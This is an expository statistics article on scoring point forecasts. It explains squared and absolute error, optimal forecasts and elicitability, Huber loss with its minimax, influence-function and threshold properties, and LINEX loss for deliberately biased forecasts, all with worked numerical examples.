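# Huber, LINEX and Barron losses for scoring point forecasts

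## How a loss function decides the best point forecast

A point forecast is a single number stated in advance for an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature or next month's sales. A loss function assigns a penalty to the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and so determines which number is best to state. Two forecasters who agree completely about what may happen can therefore have good reason to state different numbers if they work under different losses. The two classical choices are squared error and absolute error. Peter Huber's loss, from 1964, behaves like squared error for small gaps and like absolute error for large ones, which limits the effect of large errors. LINEX loss, which Hal Varian introduced in 1975, grows exponentially when the forecast misses in one direction and about linearly in the other. Jonathan Barron's family of losses, which appeared between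 2017 and 2019, has an adjustable parameter that controls the treatment of large errors.

Many statisticians would rather replace point forecasts with probability distributions, which better describe an uncertain future. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shares that view but accepts that point forecasts persist for reasons including decision making, reporting requirements and tradition. Meteorologists often call them deterministic forecasts, and Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, prefer "single-valued forecast" because "point" can also mean a place on the map in weather work.

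### Scores and the optimal forecast

Let x be the forecast, Y the outcome and e = Y − x the error, so e is positive when the outcome is above the forecast. (Gneiting defines the error as x − Y, so the formulas in that paper need a change of sign to match the ones below.) A loss function L(e) assigns a penalty to an error e. A scoring function is slightly more general because its penalty can depend on the forecast and the outcome separately. Its average over many cases ranks forecasters, lowest first. Any loss function applied to the error is a scoring function, but some scoring functions can't be written in terms of the error alone. Absolute percentage error, for example, divides the size of the error by the outcome, so an error of 2 counts as 50% when the outcome is 4 and 5% when it is 40. It was the most popular measure in three surveys of business forecasters between 1995 and 2007 that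 Gneiting cites, while academic papers leaned towards squared error.

Before the outcome Y is known, a forecaster with a probability distribution for Y can compute the expected score of each possible forecast x, which is the average penalty over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The optimal forecast, which decision theorists call the Bayes act, is the x with the lowest expected score.

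A simulation by Gneiting shows what goes wrong when forecaster and judge have not agreed on a loss. The forecasters predict a volatile daily asset price. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the price and forecasts its true mean for each day, while a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has the slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The statistician knows the process perfectly but does worse on absolute error because the mean is the wrong forecast for that loss. The optimal forecast for absolute error is a little under half the mean, because the price distribution is so lopsided. A third forecaster, who has the statistician's knowledge and states this optimal forecast each day, has an average absolute error of 0.86.

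Gneiting proposes telling forecasters in advance what to aim for. The judge can announce the scoring function and let forecasters work out the optimal forecast. Alternatively, the judge can name a functional, which is a rule that assigns a number (or a set of numbers) to a distribution, such as the mean or the median, and then score forecasts with a function that suits it. If the judge asks only for a "best prediction", some people will give a mean, some a median and some another value, as the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams observed in 2009.

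### Scoring rules are for probability forecasts

Scoring *rules* are easily confused with scoring functions because the names are similar. Under a scoring rule, the forecaster submits a whole probability distribution and receives a penalty once the outcome is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call such a rule proper when forecasters minimise their expected penalty by submitting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper when every other distribution gives a higher expected penalty. The oldest example is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7.

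Scoring functions and scoring rules overlap. The Brier score is squared error for an outcome that can only be 0 or 1, since the mean of such an outcome is the probability of a 1. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) use a single term for both in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*. A scoring function can also be turned into a scoring rule, for example by taking the mean of the submitted distribution and scoring it by squared error. Gneiting proves that the result is always a proper rule, provided the scoring function is consistent for the functional being extracted. But in this example the score depends on the forecast only through its mean, so two forecasters with the same mean get the same score even if their views of the risk are very different.

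### The condition for an optimal forecast

Finding the optimal forecast takes one step of calculus. Let ψ(e) be the derivative of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes with the error. Now raise the forecast x by a tiny amount h. Every possible error shrinks by h, so the loss at each possible outcome changes by about −h·ψ(Y − x), and the expected loss changes by −h·E[ψ(Y − x)], where E stands for the average over the forecaster's distribution. If E[ψ(Y − x)] is positive, a higher forecast would do better. If it is negative, a lower one would. At the optimum neither move can help, which leaves

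E[ψ(Y − x)] = 0.

Each possible outcome pulls the forecast towards itself with a strength given by ψ, and the optimal forecast is where the pulls balance. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, give the conditions for this argument to hold: the loss must have a derivative except at points with probability zero, the expected derivative must be finite, and a best forecast must exist inside the permitted range. They call ψ at the optimal forecast the "generalized forecast error", a name they take from the economist Clive Granger. Under any loss that meets these conditions, this generalized error averages zero, even when the ordinary error does not, and is uncorrelated with anything the forecaster knew at the time. Someone who knows the loss can therefore check past forecasts by looking for a pattern in ψ.

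For squared error, L(e) = e² and ψ(e) = 2e. The condition becomes E[2(Y − x)] = 0, so the optimal forecast is the mean, x = E[Y].

For absolute error, L(e) = |e|, and ψ is +1 when the outcome lies above the forecast and −1 when it lies below, however far apart they are. The condition becomes P(Y > x) = P(Y < x), so the best forecast is the median.

Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 5 or 22. The mean is 30/5 = 6, and the errors from 6 are −6, −5, −4, −1 and +16, which sum to zero. The median is 2, with two outcomes on either side. The calculus does not strictly cover the median here, because absolute error has a kink at e = 0 and the outcome 2 has nonzero probability (1/5). For this case we can use the slopes on each side of x. *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, derives the slope of the expected absolute error as 2P(Y ≤ x) − 1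 just to the right of x and 2P(Y < x) − 1 just to the left. At x = 2 the slopes are +1/5 and −1/5. The expected loss falls up to 2 and rises after it, so 2 is the best forecast under absolute error.

The mean and median are equal when a distribution is symmetric, but business data are often asymmetric. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives the example of a gamma distribution, a common lopsided model for demand, with mean 2 and median 1.678. If two such products sell independently, their means add up to 4, which is also the mean of the combined demand. Their medians add up to 3.356, but the median of the combined demand is 3.672. So if a retailer chooses the best forecasts under absolute error, the product forecasts may not add up to the forecast for the total.

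### Convex losses

Squared and absolute error are both convex, so their graphs never bend downwards and ψ never decreases as the error grows. When the forecast x rises, every error Y − x falls, so every ψ(Y − x) falls or stays the same, and so does the average, E[ψ(Y − x)]. For a convex loss that rises in both directions, this average therefore goes from positive at very low forecasts to negative at very high ones without ever increasing. The optimal forecasts are those at which it crosses zero, and they form an interval, which may be a single point.

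The optimal forecast is a single point whenever the loss is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches, as with squared error. The graph of absolute error consists of two straight lines, so a whole interval of forecasts can be optimal. If we drop the 22 from the example, leaving 0, 1, 2 and 5 equally likely, every forecast from 1 to 2 is a median and has the same expected absolute error, 1.5. *Quantiles as minimizers* (2014) proves that the optimal forecasts under absolute error always form a non-empty closed interval, and proves the same for the tilted versions of absolute error that penalize errors more in one direction.

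If a loss function is not convex, the set of optimal forecasts can have gaps. For example, if the loss is 0 when the forecast is within 1 of the outcome and 1 otherwise, and the outcome is 0 or 10 with equal probability, then any forecast from −1 to 1 or from 9 to 11 is optimal, but a forecast of 5 always has a loss of 1. With smoother non-convex losses, a forecast can satisfy E[ψ(Y − x)] = 0 and still be only a local minimum of the expected loss, or even a local maximum. This can happen with some members of Barron's family, but not with Huber or LINEX losses, which are convex.

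### Consistent scores and elicitable functionals

So far we have started with a loss and derived the optimal forecast, but an organisation that wants a particular number, such as the mean, must find a loss that makes that number optimal. A scoring function is consistent for a functional if forecasters who report that functional of their own distribution can expect a score at least as good as with any other report. Consistency alone is a weak requirement, because a score that is always zero is consistent for every functional. Strict consistency also requires that no other report does equally well, and a functional is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it.

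The mean and the median are both elicitable. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean if the variance is finite. If the variance is infinite, every forecast has infinite expected squared error, so the score can't rank them. Other scoring functions are also consistent for the mean, but Gneiting cites a 1971 result by Leonard Savage that squared error is the only one, up to a constant factor, among smooth scoring functions that depend only on the error. Huber, LINEX and Barron losses all depend only on the error, so they can favour a number other than the mean, except at settings where they become squared error.

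*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) notes that the variance is not elicitable. An outcome certain to be 0 has variance zero, and so does an outcome certain to be 10. If a scoring function made zero the best report in both cases, zero would also be a best report for a fair coin toss between 0 and 10, because the expected score for the toss is the average of the scores in the two certain cases. But the toss has variance 25, so the scoring function would not make the correct variance the unique best report.

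### One extreme outcome, and the direction of the error

If the last of the five outcomes changes from 22 to 102, the mean rises from 6 to 22, more than four times the second-highest outcome, while the median stays at 2. Under squared error, an outcome's pull on the forecast grows without limit as its distance from the forecast increases, so adding 80 to one of the five outcomes raises the best forecast by 16. Under absolute error, an outcome above the forecast pulls with strength 1 whether it is 22 or 102.

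| Forecast | Expected squared error, last outcome 22 | Expected absolute error, last outcome 22 | Expected squared error, last outcome 102 | Expected absolute error, last outcome 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.8 | **5.2** | 2002.8 | **21.2** |
| 6 | **66.8** | 6.4 | 1858.8 | 22.4 |
| 22 | 322.8 | 16.0 | **1602.8** | 32.0 |

The lowest value in each column is in bold. The best forecast under absolute error stays the same, but its expected loss quadruples, so a robust forecast can have an expected loss that is not robust.

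Whether the median's insensitivity to the 102 is desirable depends on where that value came from. If it is a typing error, a forecast of 22 is absurd. If the numbers are insurance claims and 102 is a real possibility, a company that sets aside 2 per policy will go bankrupt. Squared and absolute error give very different forecasts here, and other losses can give forecasts in between.

Both losses penalize a miss of 3 equally whether the outcome is above or below the forecast. In practice the direction often matters, since running out of stock and having some left over are different problems. Suppose we penalize each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast three times as much as each unit by which it falls short. Then ψ is +3 for outcomes above the forecast and −1 for outcomes below it, and the best forecast in the example moves from 2 to 5, where one outcome above balances three below.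 It stays at 5 when the last outcome moves to 102, so a loss can treat the two directions differently and still limit the effect of an extreme outcome. Anyone choosing a loss therefore has to decide separately how much one extreme outcome may count and whether to penalize errors in the two directions equally. The Huber, LINEX and Barron families handle these choices differently.

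## 1964: Huber's loss limits the effect of large errors

Huber wanted to estimate the centre of a distribution from data that are nearly normal. Most observations come from a normal distribution, but a small fraction ε come from an unknown distribution H, called the contamination, for example because someone misread an instrument or made a typing error. The distribution of the data is then F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the standard normal distribution. This estimation problem carries over to forecasting because, if we give each observation equal probability, the number that minimises the total loss over the observations is also the optimal forecast for the resulting distribution.

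Even mild contamination makes the mean less precise. In the survey *Robust Estimation*, Frank Hampel recalls John Tukey's 1960 example, in which up to 10% of the data come from a normal distribution with the same centre as the rest but three times the spread. At 10%, the mean's efficiency is about 70%, so the best possible estimate would be equally precise with only about 70% as many observations. Few of the contaminated observations would look odd in a plot of the data.

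Huber kept all the data and changed the loss, rather than deleting outliers and averaging the rest. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) explains why deletion is difficult. Recognising an outlier requires a reasonably robust estimate of the centre first, several outliers together can hide one another, and wrong deletions leave data that are still not normal.

### The loss and its derivative

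Huber's loss has a threshold k > 0. Up to the threshold it is quadratic, and beyond it the loss is linear:

L(e) = e²/2 when |e| ≤ k,

L(e) = k|e| − k²/2 when |e| > k.

Subtracting k²/2 makes the two pieces meet, and their slopes are equal at that point. The derivative ψ(e) equals e when the error is between −k and k, k when it is above that range, and −k when it is below. An outcome within k of the forecast therefore affects the forecast in proportion to its distance, as under squared error, while all outcomes farther away have an effect of the same size, k, as under absolute error.

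Take the five equally likely outcomes 0, 1, 2, 5 and 22 again, with k = 2. At a forecast of 2.5 the errors are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 2.5 and 19.5. Clipping turns them into −2, −1.5, −0.5, 2 and 2, which sum to zero, so 2.5 is the optimal forecast. If 22 becomes 102, the last error grows to 99.5 but its clipped value is still 2, and the forecast stays at 2.5. Other thresholds give other forecasts:

| Threshold k | Optimal forecast, last outcome 22 | Optimal forecast, last outcome 102 |
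|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 80 | 6 | 22 |

In *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, Taggart (2022) calls the optimal forecast the Huber mean. It tends to the median as k shrinks towards zero and to the mean as k grows, provided the mean exists. In the example, it reaches the median, 2, at k = 1. It reaches the mean once k is at least the largest error from the mean, which is 16 with the original data and 80 after the change. Taggart also proves that the Huber mean does not depend on the shape of the distribution more than k away from it. In those regions, a forecaster needs to know only the total probability on each side.

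### Why this shape: the minimax result

Many losses have straight tails, so it is fair to ask what is special about this one. Huber's answer concerns large samples. With n observations, an estimate based on a convex loss is roughly normal around the true centre, with variance V/n, where

V = E[ψ(e)²] / (E[ψ′(e)])²

and e is now the error measured from the true centre. The numerator is large when the pulls vary a lot from one observation to the next. The denominator is large when the pulls respond strongly to a shift in the estimate, which makes the balance point sharper.

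*Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (Donoho and Montanari, 2015) describes Huber's argument as a game in which a statistician chooses ψ and an opponent chooses the contamination H. The statistician wants the ψ whose largest possible V is smallest, which is the minimax choice. Huber required H to be symmetric around the true centre, so that contamination adds noise but does not shift the target.

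If the statistician uses the mean, then ψ(e) = e and V is (1 − ε) plus ε times the average squared size of the contaminated errors, so the opponent can make V as large as they like. If the statistician clips the errors at k, a contaminated observation beyond the threshold adds k² to the average in the numerator and nothing to the one in the denominator, however far away it is. V is largest when the opponent puts all the contamination outside the range from −k to k, and even then it is finite. A small k reduces the effect of the contamination but also throws away information from the good data, so an intermediate value must be best.

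That argument bounds the loss from clipping but does not prove that some other ψ couldn't do better. To prove it, Huber let the opponent move first. Suppose the statistician knows the distribution F, with density f. The best reply is then maximum likelihood, ψ = −f′/f, which gives V = 1/I(F). Here I(F) = E[(f′/f)²] is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data from F can locate the centre. The opponent should therefore choose the F with the least Fisher information, the *least favourable distribution*. Writing φ for the standard normal density, its density is

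f(y) = (1 − ε)φ(y) when |y| ≤ k,

f(y) = (1 − ε)φ(k)·exp(−k(|y| − k)) when |y| > k.

This density is normal in the middle and falls off exponentially in the tails. The statistician's best reply, −f′/f, is the clipped error, equal to y in the middle and ±k in the tails. The opponent can't improve on this density either, because all of its contamination lies beyond k. Neither player gains by changing their choice, so Huber's ψ is the minimax solution.

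The equation for k comes from the requirement that the density's total probability is 1. The middle contributes (1 − ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k)) and the two tails together contribute (1 − ε)·2φ(k)/k. Setting the sum to 1 and rearranging gives

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

The solution is k ≈ 1.40 for 5% contamination and k ≈ 1.14 for 10%, in units of the standard deviation of the good data, so clipping starts at smaller errors when contamination is higher. At 10%, the worst-case V is 1.49 for Huber's ψ, 1.94 for the median and infinite for the mean.

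This guarantee holds for estimating one number, or a few, from many observations. Forecasters often fit regressions with many coefficients, and Donoho and Montanari show that the guarantee can then fail. With m observations per coefficient, the worst-case variance rises from 1/I to 1/(I − 1/m), where I is the smallest Fisher information the opponent can reach. The variance becomes infinite when I falls to 1/m, which happens at 19.2% contamination if there are two observations per coefficient. In their simulation with 500 observations and 250 coefficients, moving the outliers from ±10 to ±100 left the standard error near 1.9 at 5% contamination, but raised it from 5.6 to 37.9 at 18.75%.

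### The usual threshold and its efficiency

Hardly anyone knows ε in advance, so in practice people choose k by its cost when the data are clean. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, give the usual choice as k = 1.345 standard deviations, which has 95% efficiency relative to the mean under normal data. In other words, a Huber estimate from 100 normal observations is about as precise as the mean of 95. Hu and Wiens (2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, give the variance under normal data as

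V = [1 − 2kφ(k) + 2(k² − 1)Φ(−k)] / (1 − 2Φ(−k))².

For normally distributed errors with variance 1, the asymptotic variance of Huber's estimator is 1.053 at k = 1.345, compared with 1 for the mean. As k approaches zero, the variance rises to π/2, the value for the median, so the median is only about 64% as efficient as the mean.

In Tukey's example with 10% contamination, V is about 1.80 for both the mean and the median, and about 1.30 for the Huber estimate with k = 1.345. The Huber estimate's variance is therefore 28% lower than the mean's in this example, though it is 5% higher when the data are clean. The usual threshold is also close to a minimax choice for contamination of about 5.8%, the ε that Huber's equation gives for k = 1.345.

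### Influence function and breakdown point

Hampel, in a doctoral thesis from the late 1960s, approached robustness by asking what happens to an estimate when the data change a little. The *influence function* is the effect on the optimal forecast of adding a very small probability of an outcome y, divided by that probability. For an optimal forecast T under a loss with derivative ψ, it is

IF(y) = ψ(y − T) / E[ψ′(Y − T)].

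The numerator is the new outcome's pull on the forecast, and the denominator is the rate at which the other outcomes' opposing pull grows as the forecast moves towards the new outcome.

The influence of an outcome y on the mean is y − T, which has no limit. In the running example, adding a 1% probability of the outcome 1,000 raises the mean from 6 to 15.94. For the Huber mean, the denominator is the probability that the outcome lies within k of the forecast. With k = 2, only the outcomes 1 and 2 are that close to the forecast of 2.5, so the denominator is 2/5 and the influence can't exceed 2/(2/5) = 5. Adding a 1% probability of 1,000 therefore raises the Huber mean by about 0.05, and adding a 1% probability of a million instead would raise it by the same amount.

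The median needs a separate derivation because its ψ jumps at zero. Loh derives its influence function as ±1/(2f(T)), where f(T) is the outcome's density at the median and the sign depends on whether y is above or below the median. Under a standard normal distribution, the largest influence is 1.25 for the median and 1.64 for the Huber mean with k = 1.345.

Hampel looked for the estimate with the smallest variance under normal data among those whose largest influence stays below a chosen limit, and arrived at Huber's ψ again. *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015), a set of course notes, shows why the two problems share an answer. Let A be the value of V under clean normal data and γ the largest influence. For any ψ that never decreases, the worst-case V is

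A/(1 − ε) + εγ²/(1 − ε)².

Minimising the worst-case variance therefore amounts to minimising the ordinary variance plus a penalty on influence, and ε sets the size of the penalty. The notes treat Hampel's problem as the meaningful one and Huber's as "just a nice mathematical elaboration". That seems harsh, but Hampel's version has the advantage of not assuming an opponent who picks the worst case.

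The influence function describes the effect of tiny amounts of contamination. For large amounts, the *breakdown point* is the smallest share of the data that can move the estimate without limit when replaced with arbitrary values. One bad observation is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point approaches zero as the sample grows. The median and the Huber mean both have a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible for any estimate that shifts along with the data. In the example with k = 2, replacing both 5 and 22 with a million leaves the Huber forecast at 2.5. If 2 also becomes a million, three outcomes pull the forecast upwards with strength 2 each, the other two can't balance them, and the forecast jumps to nearly a million.

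A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite, and the estimate may still be far from the true value. Klooster and Nielsen object to the common practice of promoting an estimate for its breakdown point, which concerns heavy contamination, while choosing k for its efficiency with no contamination.

### The threshold needs an estimate of scale

The threshold k has the same units as the outcome, so changing the units without rescaling k can change the optimal forecast. With outcomes in thousands of dollars and k = 2, the optimal forecast in the example is $2,500. If we rewrite the outcomes in dollars and keep k = 2, it becomes $2,000, the median. Huber loss lacks positive homogeneity, a property that Debrauwer, Gijbels and Herrmann (2024) list in *Generalized extremiles and risk measures of distorted random variables*. A loss has this property if multiplying the forecast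 and outcome by the same positive number multiplies the loss by a fixed power of that number. Squared and absolute error both have it, so the mean and the median don't have this problem with units.

The usual solution is to divide the error by an estimate of the spread, σ, before clipping, which is the same as setting the threshold at 1.345σ. The standard deviation is a poor choice for σ because outliers inflate it, which raises the threshold meant to limit their effect. In the example, the standard deviation is 8.17, so the threshold is 11.0 and the optimal forecast is 4.75. Changing the 22 to 102 raises the standard deviation to 40.0, the threshold to 53.8 and the forecast to 15.5.

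A robust alternative is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the data from their median. Dividing it by 0.6745 makes it match the standard deviation for normal data. Hu and Wiens use the same idea in regression, with the median size of the residuals. In the example, the distances from the median are 2, 1, 0, 3 and 20. Their median is 2, so σ ≈ 2.97 and the threshold is about 3.99. The optimal forecast is 3.0 whether the last outcome is 22 or 102.

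This makes the threshold k usable but not optimal. *Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression* (2025) reports no practical rule for the best threshold, because it depends on the scale of the errors, which is usually unknown. In regression the problem is circular, because finding the errors requires a fitted model and fitting the model requires a threshold. Hu and Wiens alternate between the two steps.

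### When the outliers are all on one side

Huber's theorem assumes symmetric contamination, but real contamination is often one-sided. A stuck sensor, for example, may only read too high. Klooster and Nielsen prove that when a fixed share of the data consists of outliers on one side, the median and the Huber estimate both converge to the wrong value as the sample grows. If 10% of the data are far above the rest, the median ends up 0.14 standard deviations too high and the Huber estimate with k = 1.345 ends up 0.18 too high. Both errors are modest, and Loh shows that no estimate that shifts along with the data has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. The usual robust estimates of scale are also wrong, so confidence intervals built on them are unreliable.

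Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, reworked the minimax problem to allow asymmetric contamination and judged estimates by bias and variance together. Klooster and Nielsen find that redescending losses, which nearly ignore extreme outcomes, recover the right centre if the outliers are far enough away and not too numerous. Barron's family includes losses of this kind. Reliable confidence intervals would still need a consistent estimate of scale, and Klooster and Nielsen call their results "disappointing". They instead suggest least trimmed squares, which fits only the observations with the smallest squared errors and performs better.

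A more basic limitation for forecasters is that the Huber mean differs from the mean when the outcome has a skewed distribution, even if every observation is genuine. In the running example, the Huber mean is 2.5 and the mean is 6.

The gap between the Huber mean and the mean depends on the threshold k. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, standard deviation 1 and median 0.69. The Huber mean is 0.89 at the standard threshold of k = 1.345, 0.98 at k = 3 and 0.998 at k = 5. Anyone who wants the mean but uses the standard threshold will forecast about 11% too low. For a symmetric distribution, the mean, the median and the Huber mean coincide.

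In regression, when the spread of a skewed outcome grows with a predictor, the gap between the outcome's mean and its Huber mean grows too, and the fitted coefficients partly reflect that change. *Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity* (2026) derives the effect when the numbers of observations and predictors grow together. In this setting, the estimated coefficients centre on a combination of the true regression coefficients and the coefficients that govern the variance, so a predictor that affects only the spread of the outcome can appear to affect its level.

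### Letting the threshold grow with the sample

One way to reduce the bias is to raise the threshold k as the sample grows. A low threshold helps in a small sample, where one extreme observation can dominate the average. In a large sample, the same observation affects the average less, so k can be higher.

*Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) makes this precise by splitting the error of a Huber estimate into random variation and bias. The random variation shrinks like 1/√n. If the data have finite variance and k grows at least as fast as √n, the bias shrinks faster, even for skewed data, and becomes negligible in large samples. Huber's method then estimates the mean without his assumption of symmetry. When the data are normal, it is also as efficient as the sample mean, unlike the "median of means", which splits the data into groups and takes the median of the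 group averages.

Sun and colleagues extended this approach to regression in 2020 as adaptive Huber regression, with a threshold that depends on the sample size, the number of predictors and the moments of the noise. *Robust Tensor Regression with Nonconvexity* (2026) applies it to multidimensional arrays. There too, a smaller threshold makes the estimate more robust but moves it away from the mean. The estimate converges more slowly when the noise has infinite variance.

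A growing threshold protects against rare extremes better than against contamination. One wild observation moves the estimate by roughly k/n, which still shrinks if k grows like √n. But if a fixed share ε of the data are wild and all on one side, they move it by roughly εk, which increases with the sample size. *Adaptive Redescending Regression with q-Polynomial Losses* (2026) makes a related criticism of a "tuning-free" version of Huber regression, which sets the threshold from the data by a rule that depends on n. As n increases, the method drifts towards least squares, and in simulations with heavy-tailed noise its accuracy could fall markedly. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, which did best in those tests, but the drift follows from the design, because raising the threshold until the bias is gone also restores the influence of large errors.

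## 1969 to 2008: LINEX loss and forecasts that are biased on purpose

Huber's loss limits the effect of large errors but penalizes both directions equally. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger argued that real costs are often asymmetric. He showed that when the outcome is normally distributed, the best forecast is the mean plus a constant that depends on the loss. Under an asymmetric loss, a good forecaster will therefore miss in the same direction on average. Granger and Paul Newbold later wrote that a symmetric distribution is easy to accept as an assumption, but a symmetric cost is much harder to accept (cited in Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997, *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*).

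Call centres, for example, pay for idle staff when they forecast too many calls and keep callers waiting when they forecast too few. Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2018), in *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, put staff costs at 60–70% of a call centre's operating budget. There is no reason to expect the two errors to be equally harmful.

In 1975, Hal Varian used the example of a tax assessor who estimates the value of houses. If an assessment is too low, the town loses tax revenue roughly in proportion to the error, but if it is too high, the owner may appeal, and the costs of the dispute can grow much faster than the error. Varian wanted a loss that was roughly linear for underestimates and steep for overestimates. The name LINEX is short for "linear-exponential".

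### The formula

LINEX loss has a parameter a, which can be any number except zero:

L(e) = exp(ae) − ae − 1.

Its derivative is

ψ(e) = a(exp(ae) − 1).

The loss is zero when the forecast is right and positive otherwise. If a is positive, the exponential term dominates when the outcome is above the forecast. When the outcome is far below the forecast, that term nearly vanishes, leaving a loss of about a|e| − 1. The pull of an outcome on the forecast, ψ, therefore grows without limit as the outcome rises above the forecast and levels off at −a as it falls below. A negative a reverses this. Varian's assessor needs a negative a, because an assessment that is too high makes e = Y − x negative.

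For a = 0.5, the losses are:

| Size of the miss | Loss if the outcome is above the forecast | Loss if the outcome is below the forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.107 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.72 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 142.4 | 4.0 | 35.5 |

The asymmetry grows with the size of the miss, whereas a tilted absolute error keeps the same ratio for all misses. Large misses on the side penalized more heavily can also dominate an average score. With a = 0.5, one outcome 10 above the forecast adds as much loss as 72 outcomes that are 3 above it. Under squared error, it would add as much as 11.

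As a approaches zero, LINEX turns into squared error. The exponential expands to exp(ae) = 1 + ae + a²e²/2 + …, and the rest of the formula cancels the first two terms. That leaves about a²e²/2, which is squared error times a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which forecast is best.

The parameter a has units, because the product ae must be a pure number. If the outcome is in thousands of dollars and a = 0.5, someone who switches to dollars must also change a to 0.0005. Otherwise the same error counts as if it were a thousand times larger. Huber's threshold k must instead be multiplied by 1,000.

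### The optimal forecast

The condition E[ψ(Y − x)] = 0 becomes E[exp(a(Y − x))] = 1. The forecast x is not random, so we can take exp(−ax) out of the average and solve for x:

x = (1/a) log E[exp(aY)].

This forecast is the only optimal one, because LINEX is strictly convex. In finance it is called the entropic risk measure, one of the convex risk measures. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (Cressie, 2022) uses Jensen's inequality to show which side of the mean it falls on. (Cressie defines the error as forecast minus outcome, so the signs are converted here.) The exponential function is convex, so E[exp(aY)] is at least exp(aE[Y]). Taking logs and dividing by a shows that the forecast is above the mean when a is positive and below it when a is negative, unless the outcome is certain.

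If the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(aY)] = exp(aμ + a²σ²/2), and the formula reduces to

x = μ + aσ²/2.

With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and a = 0.5, the optimal forecast is 10 + 0.5 × 4/2 = 11. The outcome will be below this forecast about 69% of the time.

For any distribution with a finite optimal forecast, the exponential term averages 1 at the optimum and cancels the −1, so the expected loss is a(x − μ). In the example this is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A forecaster who reports the mean, 10, has an expected loss of 0.649, about 30% more.

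Arnold Zellner brought LINEX into Bayesian estimation in 1986. Suppose we want to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with known variance σ² from n observations. Without prior information, a Bayesian's beliefs about the mean are normal, centred on the sample average, with variance σ²/n. The best estimate under LINEX is therefore the sample average plus aσ²/(2n). Zellner showed that this estimate has a lower expected loss than the sample average whatever the true mean is. The correction shrinks towards zero as n grows, because more data reduce the uncertainty about the mean. When forecasting the next observation, however, even a forecaster who knows the mean exactly should add aσ²/2 to it.

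The LINEX forecast for the sum of two independent outcomes is also the sum of their individual forecasts, because E[exp(a(Y₁ + Y₂))] is the product of the two expectations and its log is the sum of their logs. Medians lack this property, as the retailer with two gamma-distributed products found. With a = 0.5, the LINEX forecast is 2.77 for each product and 5.55 for the total, with the 0.01 difference due to rounding. If the two demands are correlated, the forecasts generally don't add up.

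Cressie suggests a rule of thumb for choosing a in flood forecasts, where underpredicting a river's crest is worse than overpredicting it. An Australian insurance executive said in 2022 that 97% of the money spent on such disasters goes to cleaning up and 3% to prevention and planning. Cressie takes this as a reason to aim for the 97th percentile, which for a normal distribution is 1.88 standard deviations above the mean. Setting aσ/2 = 1.88 gives a = 3.76/σ.

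Cressie derives the rule from an approximation for small variances, but aσ = 3.76 is not small. The approximation, μ + aσ²/2, is exact for normal outcomes but can be far from the correct value for others. For the five equally likely outcomes 0, 1, 2, 5 and 22, it gives a forecast of 21.4, while the exact formula with the same a gives 18.5.

Claeskens and Hjort (2026), in *Focused Information Criteria*, describe how to choose a statistical model by estimating each candidate's LINEX risk for one quantity of interest and taking the candidate with the lowest risk. They too are thinking of floods and use the opposite sign for the error.

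### The best bias changes with the variance

Granger adds a constant on the assumption that the uncertainty stays the same over time. Christoffersen and Diebold drop that assumption, since financial and economic series often alternate between calm and volatile periods. If the outcome is normal given what the forecaster knows, the best forecast under any loss applied to the error is the current mean plus a term that depends only on the loss and the current variance. For LINEX, that term is a/2 times the current variance. For other distributions, the term can also depend on features such as skewness, but not on the mean.

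Under LINEX, the variance goes directly into the forecast, whereas under squared error a model of the variance is useful only if it helps to estimate the mean. A forecaster who predicts the mean perfectly can therefore still do badly under LINEX.

Christoffersen and Diebold compare the optimal forecast with two simpler ones. One is the mean, and the other is the mean plus a constant set for the average variance. Suppose the mean is always 10, a = 0.5 and the variance is 4 on average. Their formulas then give:

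| Variance today | Optimal forecast | Expected loss of the optimal forecast | Expected loss of forecasting 11 | Expected loss of forecasting 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.25 | 0.125 | 0.187 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.649 |
| 9 | 12.25 | 1.125 | 1.368 | 2.080 |

On the calm day, the forecaster who ignores the asymmetry does better than the one who always adds 1. In this example, their ranking reverses at a variance of about 1.9. Below that, adding 1, though right on average across days, exceeds what the day requires by so much that adding nothing is better.

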